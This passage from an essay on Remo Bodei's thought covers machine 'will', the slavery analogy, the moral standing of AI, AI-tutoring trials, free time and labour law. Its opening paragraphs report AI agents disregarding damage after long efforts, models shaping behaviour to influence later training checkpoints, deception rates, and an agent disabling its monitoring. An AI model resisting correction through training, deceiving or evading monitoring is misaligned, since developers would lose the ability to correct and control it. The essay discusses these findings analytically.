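*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the website LessWrong, offers another possible explanation for recent incidents involving AI agents. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, a model may give little weight to the damage an action would do, even if it can describe that damage. People do this too. If this is right, the fault lies in how the model weighs consequences, and no hidden plan is needed to explain the incidents.

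The same essay also describes behavior that suggests something closer to a lasting purpose. Models sometimes adjust their behavior based on how it will affect later checkpoints, the versions of a model that further training produces. In some cases they describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. This is worrying because developers rely on training to correct a model's mistakes, and a model could in principle use the same foresight to preserve those mistakes.

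However, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, so a newer model is not necessarily more deceptive.

These findings don't settle whether machines have a will. A system that keeps pursuing a goal when nobody has asked it to has part of what people mean by "will", and a model that takes its successors into account when it acts may come close to that. But a system's behaviour cannot show whether anything matters to it. Ferraris, who thinks machines have nothing at stake, could accept all of these findings.

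The engineers in charge may not care much about this distinction. If an agent disables their monitoring, they have lost some control over it, whether or not it wanted anything. But losing control of a servant is different from having to serve it. Slaves who lied to their owners, worked slowly and broke tools were still slaves. To become a master, a machine would need enough power over people that they could not simply refuse its demands or switch it off. If people could not run their hospitals or feed their cities without it, they would already have given it most of that power. Dependence on machines therefore matters even to someone who fears only machines with a will.

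### Whether machine servants could be slaves

The comparison with slavery also raises the opposite possibility, that people might wrong the machines. Balistreri thinks present robots have neither consciousness nor feelings, so switching one off does not harm it. A person who enjoys tormenting a robot may still reveal a flaw in his character or make it worse. But if machines came to have moral standing, producing them only to exploit them would be wrong, since it would bring slavery back. He adds that people would then have to treat them as full citizens.

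The harms might not be quite the same. If somebody destroyed such a machine, its owner could load its saved memory into a new body, which Balistreri thinks would considerably reduce the damage. It would also be hard to say when a machine begins to have standing. He reports the view of another philosopher, Pierpaolo Marrone, that thought comes in degrees, as a colour can be more or less intense.

Bodei's history gives some reason to be careful about who judges whether AI feels anything. He writes in the introduction that masters could not fully deny that their slaves were human, so they described them ambiguously, as a link between animal and human being or between object and person. They also profited from this description. Companies that sell AI have a similar interest in concluding that their products feel nothing. This is a reason for others to check the conclusion, though it does not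 show that the conclusion is false.

A company could also profit from the opposite mistake. If the law gave a chatbot a right to go on existing, its owner could invoke that right against a regulator who wanted to shut it down. This would weaken people's control over the machine and give the owner more power over them.

Aristotle was wrong to believe that some people are by nature fit only to obey. But engineers might build a machine that matches his description, one that understands orders and is content to carry them out. If the machine could feel anything, contentment would make its life better but would not make it free in the sense Bodei wanted to recover. It would still have a master, and would be content with him only because its makers had designed it to be.

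## Education, memory and free time as defences of autonomy

Bodei hopes that education can keep people in charge of machines that do much of their thinking. It would have to continue throughout life, so that people do not become *protesi stupide di macchine intelligenti*, "stupid prostheses of intelligent machines". Such a person would supply what the machine lacks, such as legs to walk to the next shelf, much as an artificial hand does for someone without a hand. Baccelli quotes a passage where Bodei asks whether man will end up as the *organon*, or "arm", of an artificial *logos* and an artificial *bouletikon*. *Bouletikon* is Aristotle's term for the faculty of deliberation, which he thought slaves lacked. The stupid prosthesis therefore resembles Aristotle's slave, the animate tool, but with a machine deliberating instead of a master.

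### Learning to stay in charge

According to the Sapienza Università di Roma synopsis, Bodei wants an education that teaches people to work in "intelligent spaces". Reviewers say little about what he would put on the curriculum, but the danger he describes gives some idea. In another passage Baccelli quotes, Bodei fears that constant exposure to blind thoughts "formatted" by others could dull people's minds, weaken their wills and blur their imagination. They might eventually lose the faculty of judgment and take their opinions from whoever markets them best. Teaching people how to operate the machines would do little to prevent this.

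An accountant whose firm buys a tax-return program can learn in a day how to enter receipts and submit the result. Learning how the program determines which expenses are deductible, and where it tends to make errors, would take her much longer, but she needs that knowledge to have good grounds for refusing to sign a return. The short course might save her job, yet she could still be a prosthesis in Bodei's sense. Baccelli reports a similar distinction in the work of the philosopher Giovanni Mari, who expects social conflict over whether training should provide skills alone or develop the whole person.

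Miguel Benasayag, a philosopher and psychoanalyst whom Madrussan interviewed in *Colonizzati e pensanti*, is also critical of lifelong learning. He thinks that "learning to learn" has come to mean learning to forget. He thinks schools that teach interchangeable competences treat the brain as hardware and thoughts as programs, so each new program can overwrite the last. He would rather teach children how living beings differ from machines, beginning with their bodies, fears and joys. He considers keeping children away from AI a lost cause and does not want to try. A boy in love with the girl next door will ask ChatGPT what to do, and Benasayag wants him to treat the answer as raw material that he still has to work through himself.

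This is a fair objection to retraining people every few years for whatever jobs have not been automated. It is weaker against Bodei, who gives memory a large place in his account of how to live.

### What AI tutors teach

Machines can also do some of the teaching. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen half of the 48 maths classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half of their lessons. The teacher set the goal of each lesson, the pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on the final test, roughly the difference between the 50th and 60th percentiles.

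Google and Fab AI equate the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. The stronger pupils benefited most. On the trend the researchers estimated, a pupil who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who began one below gained only about 0.06.

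The pupils' questions changed too. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, reports that the share of questions aimed at building a skill rose from 68 to 90 per cent between the first week and the last, while requests for solutions fell from 25 to 10 per cent. This is the most encouraging evidence for Bodei's hopes, because it concerns what pupils wanted from the AI. But Google had tuned Gemini to put understanding before direct answers, so the pupils may have just learned which questions worked.

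Pupils in Tennessee who were given an AI tutor mostly did not use it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two school years. Within each school, they randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to practise on the Khan Academy website during daily remedial maths sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, some of which used other software.

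Maths scores in the chosen grades rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, the site's founder, emphasises the 0.14 that Oreopoulos and Low estimate for a full year of active participation. Like the lower figures, this covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show what the tutor added.

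The tutor probably added little, because the pupils seldom talked to it. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". This is a problem for lifelong education in general, because adults have no teacher to make them attend and may also ignore available help.

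An AI that gives answers freely can harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. Teachers' involvement in the design may also matter. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), a study of 7,200 students, reports better learning with AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. The teachers in Sierra Leone had also planned their own lessons.

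Homework marks can also reflect the AI's work as well as the student's. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial with 153 students learning to write proofs, those with earlier access to AI help scored 2.56 points higher on their homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 69.95, against 71.52 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People may not notice what they have learned, either. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI improved students' test scores but not their own estimates of what they knew. It also reports an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. On the whole, people can learn from AI, so Bodei has no reason to keep it out of the classroom.

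But the tests do not measure what he means by judgment. Ghahramani calls Gemini's way of teaching by questions "Socratic". In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry until the boy sees how to double the area of a square. The boy has learned something and might well pass a test on it the next day, but Socrates chose the problem and asked the questions, and the boy is still Meno's slave after the lesson.

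A maths test measures whether pupils can reach an answer somebody else has set. To study independent judgment, researchers would have to find out, for example, whether pupils notice the tutor's mistakes, or what they choose to ask when nobody has set them a lesson. They would also have to check again months later, when the pupils no longer had the tutor.

### Work too fast for thought

Judgment takes time, and the last part of Bodei's book is about how people spend their time. According to the synopsis, knowledge and work went together in a craftsman's workshop. Taylorism, the system of timed and divided factory labour named after the engineer Frederick Taylor, transferred that knowledge to managers. Bodei quotes Simone Weil, the French philosopher who took factory jobs in the 1930s to learn what the work was like. She found that workers had to move faster than they could think, which left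 no room for reflection or even daydreaming, and she wrote that under those conditions "one cannot be free".

The workers in Weil's factory could hold any opinion and vote as they pleased, but for most of the day they could not follow a thought to its end, so nobody had to forbid them to think. Bodei's older notion of freedom as having no master does not quite capture this, because a self-employed driver who races from one delivery to the next may have no boss and still be unable to finish a thought.

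Automation might give people this time back. Nobody knows how much, since the forecasts Baccelli cites from Bodei's book range from 5 to 47 per cent of jobs. Bodei expects abundant free time only in the more fortunate parts of the world, and is not sure people there will enjoy it. They may fill it with deadlines and try to collect as many experiences as possible. Someone with three free days a week can easily fill them with daily language-app exercises, gym sessions and a list of cities to visit, and so have no more time to think than Weil's workers did, even without a foreman.

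Bodei also asks what will happen to people's identity and autonomy when they no longer have to shape themselves through hard work. If machines supplied them with everything, they would be like Hegel's lord, who does not develop because he does not work. Rigotti imagines them guided and looked after like infants through centuries of boredom.

This worry overstates how much paid work develops people. Raising a child or learning the cello also presents obstacles, and few people have developed much by packing boxes. Baccelli has a more practical objection. He quotes Marx's remark that free time on one side corresponds to enslaved time on the other, and he expects delivery riders and immigrant farm labourers to go on working in near-servile conditions while others have free time to fill.

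### Memory and the cable

For those who do have the time, Bodei recommends cultivating memory and pausing now and then. The synopsis quotes his description of such a pause as a time that is "neither ecstasy nor mask of eternity". He means a voluntary break in the drift of ordinary life, which requires no mystical experience. It lets people reconnect with the people and events that made them who they are, and disconnect from the excess of information and relationships that fills their minds. Rigotti also mentions silence, darkness and the simple life, with Diogenes in his barrel as one example.

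The last part of the book is titled "The anchor and the cable". Bodei borrows an ancient Stoic's comparison of time to a ship's cable, whose fibres twist around one another but still form a fairly coherent whole. He wants people to uncoil the past by remembering it, join it to the present and carry it into the future. The strands also stand for a person's relations with himself and with others. In a line Rigotti quotes, a personality is stronger the more threads it has woven together and the better it has tied them. She adds an anchor at the end of the cable, which a wise sailor sometimes drops to stop and think.

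The image helps to explain why memory should protect autonomy. A woman may remember that her father's employer promised new machines would make everyone's work easier, and remember what happened afterwards. She can then compare that experience with the promises she hears today. Without that memory, she could judge them only by the arguments of the people making them. The comparison may mislead her, since the new machines may be different, but she is at least making up her own mind.

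In *On Divination*, Cicero reports a Stoic version of the image, in which time passes like a rope uncoiling and brings nothing new, because everything that will happen is already in the coil. Bodei does not seem to share this fatalism. Fondazione Pirelli notes that he ends the book with Seneca's exclamation about how often the unexpected has happened.

The last chapter has a section on "the lesson of the classics". Bodei's use of Roman law to recover an older notion of freedom is one example of what old texts can teach.

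### Private habits and public power

These defences do little about the owners of machines. A borrower who switches off her phone every Sunday may think more clearly, but the bank still keeps its rule secret. Bodei admits this limit in the introduction, where he asks whether people will be able to reinvent themselves through techniques for interrupting the flow of time, and adds that the effects will concern only their private lives.

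Others have therefore looked for a public answer. The psychologist Silvia Vegetti Finzi calls for a collective project and new laws. Baccelli wants unions and political parties to put work back at the centre of their programmes. He warns against relying on a change of mentality or the repentance of those who hold economic power. In a discussion of the book with Baccelli and Henry (*Iride*, 2021), Federico Tomasello compares the challenges and opportunities of the digital revolution with those of industrial technology.

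The history of industry supports the case for law, because inner calm could not have shortened the working day. Textile machines let workers produce far more cloth in an hour, but they did not shorten the day, and many mill owners lengthened it to get more out of the machines. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours a day, after workers and their allies had campaigned for more than fifteen years.

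Bodei could reply that he never offered pauses and memory as a substitute for politics. Borsari reports Bodei's view that civilisation has to restrain conflict and selfishness, and does so above all through education and democratic politics. Education and politics depend on each other. A legal right to an explanation does little for a borrower who doesn't ask for one or can't tell when the bank's answer is evasive. Rigotti also gives the pauses a political use, since people can spend them thinking about how to end domination.

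He also practised education in public. The philosophy festival he helped create has drawn thousands of people to the squares of Modena, Carpi and Sassuolo since 2001. Rigotti, who admired it, wonders whether the same people will nevertheless vote for politicians who promote exclusion and hatred.

This reply is convincing for people who already have some time and security, but much less so for the warehouse worker with the headset. He cannot stop to reflect without falling behind, so he needs a limit on his pace before he can use any of Bodei's advice. He and his colleagues would probably have to organise to get one. Baccelli sees a circular problem here, which he calls Marx's paradox. Workers become a united class only by struggling together, but they need organisation and a favourable political setting before they can struggle effectively. The mill workers faced a similar problem, because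 they had to campaign for a shorter working day in the little free time they had.
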